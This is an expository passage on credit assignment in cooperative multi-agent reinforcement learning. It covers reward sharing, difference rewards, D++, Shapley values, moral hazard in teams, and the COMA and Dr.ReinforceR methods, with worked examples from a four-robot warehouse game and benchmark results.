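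In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting, and cooperating gives the other agent 3. If both keep a share s of their own reward and give the rest to the other, defecting is worth s and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s). These are equal at s = 3/4, which is the self-interest level. In the four-robot game, robots that keep less than half of their earnings stop blocking, and robots that keep less than a third start clearing. The lower the self-interest level, the more severe the conflict between the individual and the group.

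Equal sharing can make agents give away more reward than necessary if they affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues give an example with three agents in a ring, where cooperating gives 3 to the next agent and nothing to the third. With equal sharing, the agents can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If each agent shares only with the one whose choice affects it, they can keep 3/4. The difference grows with the size of the team. In the warehouse with 100 robots, a robot that shared equally with all the others would have to give away about 98.5% of its reward before clearing became worthwhile. If it shared only with the three robots in its own aisle, it would have to give away two thirds. Willis and colleagues show how to use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find the best pattern of sharing.

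The method is designed for self-interested agents that agree to a contract, so it is meant to keep transfers small. A designer who controls every agent's reward has no such need to keep them small, and the smallest sufficient transfer makes cooperation only barely worthwhile. The designer can still use that threshold to measure how much sharing a task needs.

In longer games, nobody can calculate the threshold directly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one and adding others until the game was full. Then they increased reward sharing in stages and looked for the point at which the group's total reward was highest. The test was demanding because the agents had to abandon selfish policies that already worked for them.

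In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain in the patch. The average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the threshold lies between 29% and 33%. In Clean Up, it lay between 25% and 29%. Before training with sharing, the cleaners in Clean Up left the river as soon as apples appeared. Afterward, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. The threshold estimates come from five runs per game, and Willis and colleagues note that longer training or more runs could shift them.

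Converting the results to τ and g makes them comparable with the earlier experiments.

| Game | Agents | τ | g | Result at this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, second run (Berner and colleagues) | 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | Won over 98% of games against the original system |
| Clean Up (Radke and colleagues) | 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Earned 33% more than with full team reward |
| Commons Harvest (Willis and colleagues) | 7 | 0.82 | 0.40 | Least sharing that reached the best total |
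| Clean Up (Willis and colleagues) | 7 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Least sharing that reached the best total |

The values are close, but they do not establish a general rule, because each team of researchers tried only a few weights and the threshold can be higher, as in the four-robot game. They are still a reason to test values of τ near the top of the range, since an even split among seven agents gives a g of only 0.125.

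Willis and colleagues also took new agents that had played only alone and trained them at either the estimated threshold or full team reward. Both produced cooperation, but agents at the threshold earned more in both games. The researchers suggest that agents that kept more of their own reward could more easily learn the effects of their actions and were less likely to become lazy. This agrees with Radke and colleagues' result in Clean Up.

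Sharing reward did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward the whole group. Even a selfish agent benefits in the long run from eating the kind that rewards everyone, although the game looks like a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so the other agents then eat more of the kind that rewards everyone too. Agents learned to eat this kind when the researchers added players gradually, and further sharing slightly reduced the total reward.

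Even with the best mixture of individual and team reward, seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected fewer apples than one agent that had the map to itself. Under full team reward, all seven would have earned more if one had followed the policy learned by a lone agent and the other six had stood in an empty corner.

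## Difference rewards: paying each agent for what it adds

Under every mixture of individual and team reward, the designer can make an agent take account of its teammates only by including their results in its reward, and those results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. A difference reward subtracts much of the unrelated variation:

D = G(actual actions) − G(same actions, but with this agent's replaced by a default)

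Suppose the default in the four-robot game is to stand idle. An idle robot adds nothing to team output, so D is 3 for clearing, 2 for hauling and 0 for blocking, whatever the other robots do. In the mixed round with two haulers, one clearer and one blocker, individual reward gave the clearer −1 and the blocker 4, whereas the difference reward gives them 3 and 0.

### Alignment and learnability

The theory comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked on large teams of learning agents at NASA's Ames Research Center. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, define two properties that a reward should have. Let z stand for everything the team does and z′ for an alternative that differs only in what agent i does. The rewards are aligned ("factored", in their terminology) if, for every agent and every such pair,

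gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

where gᵢ is agent i's reward. A difference reward always passes this test. If an agent switches from one action to another while its teammates' actions stay the same, the subtracted term does not change, because it contains the default in place of the agent's action. The subtracted terms therefore cancel when the two values of D are compared, and the change in D equals the change in G. The proof works for any default, as long as the default does not depend on the action the agent actually took.

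The other property, learnability, measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions compared with everyone else's:

λᵢ = ‖∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ‖ / ‖∂gᵢ/∂z₋ᵢ‖

The numerator is the reward's sensitivity to agent i's own behaviour, and the denominator is its sensitivity to the behaviour of all the other agents. Both sensitivities are slopes, which do not exist in the four-robot game because the robots choose between discrete actions, but standard deviations can replace them. The table assumes that every robot picks one of the three actions at random.

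| Reward | Aligned? | Spread from own action | Spread from teammates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | No | 1.25 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Team reward | Yes | 1.25 | 2.16 | 0.58 |
| Difference reward, robot removed | Yes | 1.25 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Difference reward, robot idle | Yes | 1.25 | 0 | Unlimited |

The last two rows differ because an idle robot still benefits from its teammates' clearing and suffers from their blocking, so these effects cancel in the subtraction. A robot removed from the warehouse experiences neither, so they remain in D as noise. With the idle default, a robot can rank the actions correctly after trying each once. By the standard of reliability used earlier, it needs 16 trials of each action with the removal default and 38 under team reward.

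The unlimited ratio is special to this game, in which the robots' contributions add. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, point out that rewards generally cannot be both aligned and completely independent of teammates. They compare team reward to stock options, which align employees with their company but motivate them better in small firms, where they can see how their work affects the share price.

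### The eight robots again

Difference rewards also change the result of the earlier calculation, in which eight robots in two groups left copies of themselves in proportion to their payoffs. One group had 3 clearers and 1 blocker, and the other had 1 clearer and 3 blockers. If each robot's payoff is D plus 4, a clearer gets 7 and a blocker gets 4. The clearers leave 28 of the 44 copies, and their share of the population rises from 0.500 to 0.636. This gain of 0.136 is four times the 0.034 they gained when each group pooled its payoffs.

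The factor of four is the size of the group. Under pooling, a robot that clears instead of blocking adds 3 to the group's total but receives only a quarter of that. The other three robots split the rest, whether they clear or block. A difference reward gives the robot the whole 3. In a group of N, pooling would give it 3/N, so the difference reward is N times as strong.

This holds when clearers and blockers have the same average number of clearers among their groupmates, or in Hamilton's terms, when relatedness, r, is zero. Groups that form at random from a large population meet this condition, and so do the eight robots. If clearers tend to be grouped together, they also receive more of what other clearers add, and the advantage of clearing under pooling becomes (3/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). Pooling matches the difference reward when r is 1, as with 4 clearers in one group and 4 blockers in the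 other. With 2 clearers in each group, pooling has no effect. The difference reward produces the same gain of 0.136 in all three cases.

A breeder who could measure D would therefore not need to house relatives together. The companion experiment to Muir's quail study came close to this, but the breeder had to infer the birds' effects on one another from family records. A designer who has the formula for G can calculate D exactly.

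### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on a harder version of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it is neither empty nor crowded. In the simplest case they tested, 60 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with x people adds x·e^(−x/3) to team output, and this contribution is highest when x is 3.

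There are far more agents than the bar can comfortably hold, so the best arrangement puts 3 agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6. An even spread gives only about 3.4. Individual reward would lead to the even spread, because any agent in the crowd of 42 would get a higher reward by joining a group of 3.

Suppose the difference reward uses staying at home as the default. An agent in the crowd of 42 receives almost exactly 0, because its presence barely changes that night's total. If it moved to a night with 3 people, it would lower that night's total from 1.10 to 1.05 and receive −0.05, so it does better to stay in the crowd. The agents on the quiet nights receive 0.08 each and also have no reason to move.

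Each learner kept a running estimate of the reward for each of its seven options, gave recent weeks more weight, and usually picked an option with a high estimate. Wolpert and Tumer compared team reward with difference rewards based on three defaults, averaging the results over 20 runs. They also varied the number of nights each agent attended per week from one to six.

| Reward | Default | Result |
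|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Attend one seventh of each option | Good in all six versions |
| Difference reward | Stay at home | Good, with a slight decline as the number of nights rose |
| Difference reward | Attend every night | Poor with few nights, but as good as the first default with six |
| Team reward | – | Poor in all six versions, with a steep decline |

All four rewards are aligned, so the differences come from learnability. The best default imitates an agent's average behaviour, assuming the agent chooses all its options equally often, and is not an action that any agent could take. That assumption becomes less accurate as agents settle on particular nights, but the default still worked well. The default of attending every night resembles the average only when agents go out six nights a week.

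Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in a longer account, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. Team reward performed adequately in small populations but got much worse as they grew, while the difference rewards held up far better. Difference rewards can also require less communication. If the default is staying at home, an agent needs to know the attendance only on the nights it went out, whereas team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

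### Racing a teammate to a token

In the bar problem, each week's choices have no effect on the next week's. Tumer and Agogino studied a task in which earlier actions do affect later ones. Simulated rovers moved repeatedly around a grid, collecting tokens of different values that disappeared once picked up. With 40 rovers on a grid of 400 squares, individual reward did worse than random movement, because all the rovers headed for the corner with the most valuable tokens. Team reward did slightly better, but the rovers learned slowly. Difference rewards did much better, and an average-action default came close to the best possible result. When the valuable tokens were spread more widely, individual reward improved, since rovers that crowded together could still find something worth collecting.

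For example, two rovers are near a token worth 10, and a token worth 5 lies in the other direction. One rover takes the 10 just before its teammate would have reached it, and nobody collects the 5. The first rover's individual reward is 10, but its difference reward is 0, because without it the teammate would have picked up the same token one step later. If the first rover instead collects the 5 and leaves the 10 to its teammate, its difference reward is 5 and the team's total rises from 10 to 15.

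The rovers received a reward at every step, so the first rover would get 10 for taking the token and then −10 on the next step, when its teammate arrived at an empty square. The comparison has to cover every step an action can affect. If it stopped after the first step, the difference reward would encourage the same race as individual reward.

### A token that needs two robots

Difference rewards are less helpful when agents have to act together. Suppose the warehouse also contains a heavy token that is worth 10 to the team and takes at least two robots to move. If two robots carry it, neither could move it without the other, so each receives 10. If three carry it, any two could move it without the third, so each receives 0. A robot that tries to lift it alone also receives 0.

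Each reward is correct for one robot's action if the others' actions stay the same. The third carrier adds nothing, and the team would gain 2 if that robot hauled instead. But all three carriers receive the same reward of 0. If they all switch to hauling at once, the team loses the token and its output falls from 10 to 6, not counting the fourth robot.

Getting the robots to start carrying the token is harder. If all four haul, they produce 8. Two of them could raise this to 14 by carrying the token together, but a robot that tries alone gives up the 2 it would have earned by hauling and gets nothing. Team reward has the same problem, because D and G differ only by an amount the agent cannot affect and so have the same Nash equilibria. Difference rewards make it easier for an agent to see which action is better given what its teammates are doing, but they can't get a team out of a poor equilibrium.

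Random exploration might solve the problem when the token needs two robots. If each robot tries to lift the token in one round out of ten, a robot that tries will have exactly one partner about 24% of the time. If the token needed all four robots, the other three would join in only once per thousand attempts. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses such tasks by adding a reward for coordinated exploration that requires no knowledge of the task.

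Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed a more direct remedy. Instead of asking what would happen without the agent, the designer asks what would happen if the agent had helpers. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the formula:

D++(n) = [G(with n extra copies of the agent) − G(actual)] / n

The program first calculates the ordinary difference reward and the value of D++ with as many copies as the agent has teammates. If D++ is not higher, the agent receives the ordinary difference reward. Otherwise, the program adds copies one at a time until the reward increases, and the agent receives that amount. For a token that needs three carriers, a lone robot gets nothing with one copy but 10/2 = 5 with two. When a real partner arrives, one copy is enough, and each robot gets 10. Once three robots are carrying the token, copies add nothing, so each robot receives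 the ordinary difference reward.

These rewards encourage robots to go where help would be useful, so they are more likely to meet there. But the rewards are no longer aligned with team output. At a token that needs two carriers, a robot waiting alone would receive 10, the same as for carrying it with a real partner. Two robots waiting at different tokens would each receive 10 without moving either token, and neither could do better by joining the other. Dividing by n reduces the reward for waiting only if more than one helper is missing.

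Zerbel and Tumer address a related problem, in which agents waste time on tasks that too few teammates are likely to join. Their agents have to surround a structure and watch all its sides. An agent at a triangle needs two more agents and one at a hexagon needs five, but D++ gives both a positive reward. Zerbel and Tumer have an outside supervisor choose the imaginary partners. It suggests useful partners at the triangle, but at the hexagon it suggests partners that do nothing, so the agent there receives 0. Teams with a supervisor learned the desired behaviour more reliably, although the supervisor must already know which joint actions are worth learning.

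### Choosing the default

Every fixed default gives an aligned reward, so the designer can choose the one that makes learning easiest. Tumer and Agogino show that, under some approximations, learning is easiest when the designer subtracts the average of G over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the probability of each. For a robot that picks each of its three actions with equal probability, the average contribution is 5/3, so the reward is 4/3 for clearing, 1/3 for hauling and −5/3 for blocking. The same differences from the average determined the robot's learning under team reward in the replicator equation.

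However, the average changes as the agent learns. Once the robot clears more often, clearing is closer to its average behaviour, so it earns a smaller reward for clearing. Tumer and Agogino usually avoid this by keeping the assumed probabilities fixed, as Wolpert and Tumer did in the bar problem. The designer must then calculate G for an agent that attends one seventh of a night or goes partly left and partly right. This is easy with a formula for attendance, but such an action may be meaningless for a physical robot.

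A default action is also hard to choose for steering a car, because there are infinitely many possible angles and no obvious neutral one. Huang's (2027) method, described in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, stores each agent's past actions and draws one at random as the default, so nobody has to choose it by hand. A neural network estimates the team's future reward with the actual action and with the drawn one. As the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent, the drawn actions increasingly resemble what it usually does. Huang tested the method on simulated highways, where two to seven cars had to stay close together while avoiding oncoming vehicles. It outperformed several established methods, including value decomposition.

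Huang also proves that the subtraction does not bias learning. This is true of any default that does not depend on the current action, so the proof does not show that past actions are especially good defaults. A randomly drawn default also adds noise, which would have a standard deviation of 1.25 if a robot in the four-robot game had previously chosen its actions at random. Surprisingly, Huang found that a single drawn action worked better than an average over several.

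### Replaying a fire

To calculate an agent's difference reward, the designer must work out what would have happened without that agent's contribution. In the bar problem, the designer can do this with a formula. In a more complicated task, the designer can rerun a simulator once for each agent, if the simulator can return to an earlier moment.

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built such a simulator for a team of four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. Fire spreads partly at random over a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the agents move around, wet the ground or clear strips of fuel. After each step, the program replays the step without one agent's firefighting and rewards that agent for the burning it prevented. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each reward, using the same learning algorithm for all of them.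 The burn score reflects how long the squares burned, so lower is better.

| Reward | Burn score, original rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward for treating squares in or next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

Under the changed rules, ground crews had to carry and refill their water, and cleared strips could also start from burned ground. Under both sets of rules, the difference reward outperformed each of the other rewards in all eight comparisons. The local reward is close to individual reward, since an agent earns it for working near the fire even if the work saves nothing or repeats a teammate's. When two agents treat the same squares in the same way, the difference reward gives both zero, as it does with a third carrier at the token.

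The replay has to use the same random events. Otherwise, a gust that spreads the fire in one version but not in the other would be counted as the agent's effect. When Moghaddasi used independent random events for the two versions, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times as large, and 47% of the rewards were negative, although firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator.

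Replaying only one step limits the computation but weakens the guarantee of alignment. The subtracted term excludes the agent's current action but still depends on the size of the fire, which the agent's earlier actions helped determine. In principle, an agent could get more reward by letting a fire grow, because it would then have more burning to prevent. The burn scores suggest that this was not a serious problem here. A one-step replay also gives an agent no immediate reward for clearing a strip that the fire reaches ten steps later. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps to correct this.

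Many real tasks have neither a formula nor a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Moghaddasi cites work by Mitchell Colby and colleagues in which each agent learned to estimate the team's score and used the estimate to calculate its difference reward. The accuracy of the reward then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### Whether the rewards must add up

The two carriers received a total of 20 for moving a token worth 10, more than a company could afford to pay them, and a team of three carriers received nothing. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studied how incentives change when pay has to come out of what the team produces. It showed that free-riding gives an owner or manager a role besides supervision, which is to run a pay scheme that does not pay out exactly what the team produces.

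*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the theorem and its proof. Each of two or more workers chooses how much effort to make and bears the cost. The employer sees only total output, so pay can depend only on that, and the payments must add up to it. Efficient effort maximises output minus the workers' total costs. If efficiency requires effort from everyone and output rises smoothly with effort, no pay scheme of this kind makes the efficient effort levels a Nash equilibrium.

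The reason is clearest when pay also changes smoothly with output. At the efficient level, a little more effort by any worker costs exactly as much as it adds to output. A worker will work that hard only if their own pay rises by the full amount that effort adds. Since the employer cannot tell who made the effort, everyone's pay must rise by that amount. With four workers, total pay would have to rise four times as fast as output. Border also proves the result for pay schemes with sudden jumps, such as bonuses.

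The same argument applies to the version of the four-robot game where every action except idling has a private cost of 1. If all four robots clear, they produce 12. If one idles, it saves 1 and output falls to 9, so its pay must fall by at least 1 to deter idling. But the designer sees only the total output and can't tell which robot idled, so every robot's pay must fall by at least 1. Total pay then falls from 12 to at most 8, which is less than the 9 produced.

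Border shows that the problem disappears if the employer can keep some of the output. For example, the designer could pay each robot 2 if output reaches 12 and nothing otherwise. Each robot then gains 1 by clearing as long as the others do, and the designer keeps 4 of the 12 units. But if all the robots are idle, none of them gains by clearing alone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that schemes of this type do not generally achieve efficient effort when workers dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one worker when output is low, can sometimes achieve it while balancing the budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so its agents are closer to Holmström's workers, who are indifferent to risk.

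Difference rewards avoid Holmström's result differently, by using information about what each agent did. In the four-robot game with private costs, they give each clearer 3. Clearing is then the best choice whatever the others do, and the rewards add up to 12. The budget balances because the robots' contributions are additive. With the heavy token, the contributions are not additive, so the designer has to choose between a balanced budget and an aligned reward.

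The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint result into shares that add up to the whole. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. With two carriers, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each averages 5. With three, the second to join adds the 10, and each carrier is second in a third of the orders, so each averages 10/3.

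| Robots at the token | Value produced | Difference reward each | Total | Shapley value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5/2 | 10 |

The Shapley value looks fairer because it does not leave three successful carriers with nothing, but it can give agents the wrong incentive. Suppose each robot must either carry or haul. The team's best total is 14, with two carriers and two haulers. Under the Shapley value, a third robot receives 10/3 for joining the carriers and only 2 for hauling, so it joins. The fourth receives 5/2 for joining and does the same. All four end up at the token, and output falls to 10. Under difference rewards, a third carrier would receive 0, so both haulers would keep hauling.

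The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the output of every subset of the team, which for 20 agents means more than a million cases, compared with 21 for their difference rewards. Designers of some language-model teams still use Shapley-based credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines it with a shared reward for a correct answer and a separate score for tool use.

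Software agents usually don't need a balanced budget, because nobody has to pay the rewards. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, compare the designer with a financial regulator, who has to add penalties to goals that traders already have. The designer of a learning agent chooses its goals from the start. Tumer and Agogino note that difference rewards resemble the tolls and payments that the economists William Vickrey and Theodore Groves devised to make people account for their effects on others. Groves's scheme also had to stop people from lying about what they wanted, which is not a concern when the designer sets the agents' goals. Both lying and the budget become concerns again if the agents belong to different companies and their rewards are real payments.

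## COMA and learned counterfactual baselines

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for team output or a simulator that can be reset to an earlier state. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) replaced both with a neural network that learns to predict the team's result. Their method, COMA, takes the predicted result of what the team did and subtracts the average prediction over every action that one agent could have taken. This average, called a counterfactual baseline, also spares the designer from choosing a default action.

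### Actors and a critic

COMA trains two kinds of network, actors and a critic. Each actor is one agent's policy and takes as input only what that agent has seen and done, so the agents can act separately after training. The critic is used only during training. It takes the state of the whole environment, s, and all the agents' actions, u, and estimates the team's total future reward, Q(s, u). After each step, the program adjusts the critic to bring this estimate closer to the rewards that followed plus the critic's own estimate of the rewards still to come.

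Each agent's update then depends on its advantage:

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action u′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, and πᵢ(u′ᵢ) is the probability its policy gave to that action. The teammates' actions, u₋ᵢ, stay fixed. The policy update makes the agent's chosen action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the mixed round of the four-robot game, two robots haul, one clears and one blocks, and G is 7. The values in the table hold if the critic is accurate and each robot was equally likely to pick any of its actions.

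| Robot | G if it hauls | G if it clears | G if it blocks | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hauler | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20/3 | +1/3 |
| The clearer | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17/3 | +4/3 |
| The blocker | 9 | 10 | 7 | 26/3 | −5/3 |

If the teammates had acted differently, all three values in a row would have shifted by the same amount, so the advantages would have stayed the same.

A critic with a separate output for every combination of actions would need 81 outputs for four robots and more than 10⁴⁷ for 100. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as input and needs only three outputs here, one for each action of the robot it is evaluating. A single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) therefore produces a whole row of the table. The program can also process the rows for all the robots together.

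### The same gradient with less noise

A policy gradient multiplies the learning signal by the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The baseline, b, depends on the state and the teammates' actions but not on the action the agent took. Averaged over the agent's own choices, its contribution to the gradient is:

Σ πᵢ(uᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(uᵢ) b = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(uᵢ) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that π∇log π equals ∇π, and the second uses the fact that probabilities sum to one. For a robot that picks among three actions with equal probability, the update adds two thirds of the signal to its preference for clearing when it clears and subtracts one third of the signal when it does anything else. Subtracting b from the signal lowers the update by 2b/3 in a third of the rounds and raises it by b/3 in the rest, so the changes cancel on average.

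With an accurate critic, COMA follows the same expected gradient as plain team reward. The team is still the unit of selection, and COMA only makes the selection less noisy. Foerster and colleagues proved that COMA converges to a local optimum, which can still be a poor equilibrium. The proof relies on standard assumptions, including that the critic learns much faster than the actors.

The proof also shows that COMA avoids the problem that led Tumer and Agogino to keep the probabilities in their average-action default fixed. COMA's baseline changes as the agent learns, but its expected contribution to the policy gradient is zero at every update.

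The reduction in noise can be large. The next table gives the variance of a robot's update after one round, summed over its three preference scores, when all the robots act at random. The larger team is the one with 100 robots in separate aisles of four. The expected update is the same in every row.

| Signal used in the update | 4 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Team output | 33.3 | 18,622 |
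| Team output minus its average | 3.6 | 103 |
| Difference reward, with idling as the default | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| COMA's advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual remedy with a single agent is to subtract the overall average output. For four robots, the average team output is 20/3, and subtracting it in the mixed round would give every robot, including the blocker, a signal of +1/3. COMA's baseline also removes the variation due to teammates.

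Kuba and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With COMA's baseline, their upper bound on the extra variance no longer depends on the number of agents, only on a term for the agent's own exploration. That term can still be large, for instance when one agent can undo all its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

They also showed that COMA's baseline is not always the best. In their example, an agent picks one action 80% of the time and two others 10% of the time each, and the actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. COMA weights each action's value by its probability, which gives a baseline of 11.7. When the agent takes the action worth 100, the signal jumps to 88.3. The best baseline gives more weight to rare actions, because they change the policy the most, and comes to about 43.7. This cuts the variance by about a third. When all actions are equally likely, as in the four-robot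 table, the two baselines are the same. In tests on StarCraft II battles and simulated robots, the improved baseline helped both COMA and a more recent method, and in one battle it cut the variability of the gradient's size by two thirds.

### The StarCraft tests

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft. They could not easily reset the game to an arbitrary moment, so they could not replay a battle without one agent. Each unit in a small army was a separate agent that could see only as far as it could shoot. The game's built-in program controlled the opposing army. All the agents received the same reward, which was the damage they dealt minus half the damage they took, plus 10 for each kill and at least 200 for winning. They shared one actor network, with a label to identify each agent.

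The researchers compared COMA with independent learners and with two methods that also had a central critic. One, central-V, estimated only how good the situation was for the team. The other had the same critic as COMA but subtracted the average value of the situation instead of a counterfactual baseline. The table shows the mean percentage of battles won at the end of training, over 35 trials.

| Units on each side | Better of two independent learners | Central-V | Same critic, no counterfactual baseline | COMA |
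|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest mean on all four maps. It led the same critic without the counterfactual baseline by 4 to 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods were clearly separate only on the wraith map. Most of the gain over independent learning came from the central critic. With a simple hand-written rule, under which units advanced and shot one enemy at a time, the team won 63% of the battles with dragoons and zealots, more than the average for any learned method.

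### How COMA fared in later comparisons

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks in which all agents shared one reward. They tuned each algorithm separately for each family of tasks. COMA was among the weakest in most tasks and competitive in only one StarCraft II battle. The table gives the highest average return each method reached.

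| Task | COMA | Central-V | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| StarCraft II, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 3.2 | 6.7 | 21.2 |
| Foraging, 3 agents on a 10 by 10 grid | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warehouse deliveries, 4 robots on the smallest map | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

COMA had beaten Central-V on all four original maps, but Central-V scored higher than COMA in all 19 tasks that involved more than a simple payoff table. Independent Q-learning, which has no central critic, had the best result in the battle between stalkers and zealots.

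Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's estimates of the counterfactual advantage had very high variance. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because Kuba and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the critic gives exact values. A real critic has to learn them, and COMA's has to learn more than central-V's, because it needs a value for every action an agent could have taken alongside its teammates' actions. In the warehouse tasks, robots earn a reward only after delivering a requested shelf, so there is little to learn from. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that this is why COMA learned almost nothing there. Value decomposition, which also has to estimate action values, failed in the same tasks.

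The simplest tasks show a limit that even a perfect critic would not remove. In one of them, two agents earn 10 per round if they coordinate on either of two risky pairs of actions, lose heavily if they choose actions from different pairs, and earn 2 if both play safe. When the loss was 25 or more, all nine algorithms converged on the safe choice and earned about 50 of a possible 250 points over 25 rounds. A better critic would make the gradient less noisy, but the gradient would still lead to the safe choice once an agent expects its partner to make mistakes.

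COMA's early success also came from one game, StarCraft. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms considered the best in StarCraft and simulated football can do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks. Amato describes COMA as very influential but not widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization, is now the most widely used method with a central critic. Its updates use the team's advantage, without a separate counterfactual baseline for each agent.

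### How a wrong critic gives wrong credit

COMA's advantage is the difference between two predictions from the critic, the value of the action the agent took and the average value of the actions it could have taken. The proof that subtracting the average doesn't bias the policy gradient doesn't cover errors in the first prediction. If the critic overestimates all of an agent's actions by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction, but if it misjudges one action more than the others, the error affects the agent's update.

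Suppose that in the mixed round the critic predicts an output of 4 when the clearer clears, when the true value is 7, but predicts correctly for the robot's other two actions. The predictions are 6 for hauling, 4 for clearing and 4 for blocking, with an average of 14/3. The robot's advantage for clearing is 4 − 14/3 = −2/3, so it becomes less likely to clear even though clearing was the best choice. Hauling now has the highest advantage, +4/3. As the robot clears less often, there is also less data to correct the critic's error. A rarely chosen action has little weight in the baseline, but a poor estimate of its value can stop the agent from choosing it again after trying it.

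Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, give several reasons why such errors are common. The critic learns partly from its own predictions of future reward, so one error can lead to others. Its target values also depend on the agents' policies, which keep changing. And the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Castellini and colleagues measured the critic's errors in two grid games by comparing its predictions with the average result of 100 simulated continuations. In a game where agents had to spread out over landmarks, the critic overestimated most values, and its errors were larger in larger teams. In a game where predators had to keep a prey in sight, the critic of a larger team soon made very accurate predictions, but the agents had settled on a poor joint policy, a local optimum that an accurate critic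 could not guide them out of.

The critic can also be wrong because its input leaves out the agents' histories. Amato explains that critics like COMA's, which use the state of the environment without those histories, can be arbitrarily bad when agents have only partial information. In a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agents can open a door or listen for an unreliable clue to where the tiger is. A critic that uses only the state has the same value for "tiger on the left" whether the agents have heard nothing or have heard the tiger there ten times. Because listening changes only what the agents know, this critic gives it no value, and the agents learn to open a door without listening. A critic whose input includes both the state and the agents' histories avoids this bias. The problem may have been mild in StarCraft, where Amato considers remembering the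 past less important.

### Learning the reward instead of the critic

Castellini and colleagues replaced the critic with a network that predicts only the team's immediate reward. This is easier because the reward for a given state and set of actions stays the same when the agents' policies change. For each agent, their method, Dr.ReinforceR, takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the network's average prediction over that agent's possible actions. The agent's signal is the sum of these differences from the current step onward. All the agents use one central network, unlike in Mitchell Colby's earlier method.

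Using the actual reward preserves the ranking of actions. If the network's estimate for clearing has the same error, the clearer's signal is 7 − 14/3 = +7/3. The signal would have been +4/3 for hauling and −2/3 for blocking. All three values are too high by 1, but their order and the differences between them are correct.

Castellini and colleagues tested teams of up to eight agents, with ten runs for each method. In the landmark game, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned good policies with three agents but struggled as the team grew, though Dr.ReinforceR did better at every size. A version that used the exact reward function learned well at every size, which suggests that errors in the reward network limited Dr.ReinforceR's performance. In the predator game, Dr.ReinforceR did almost as well as the exact-reward version, while COMA with five or eight agents did worse than independent learners.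 The researchers chose every method's learning rates using teams of three, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap in larger teams.

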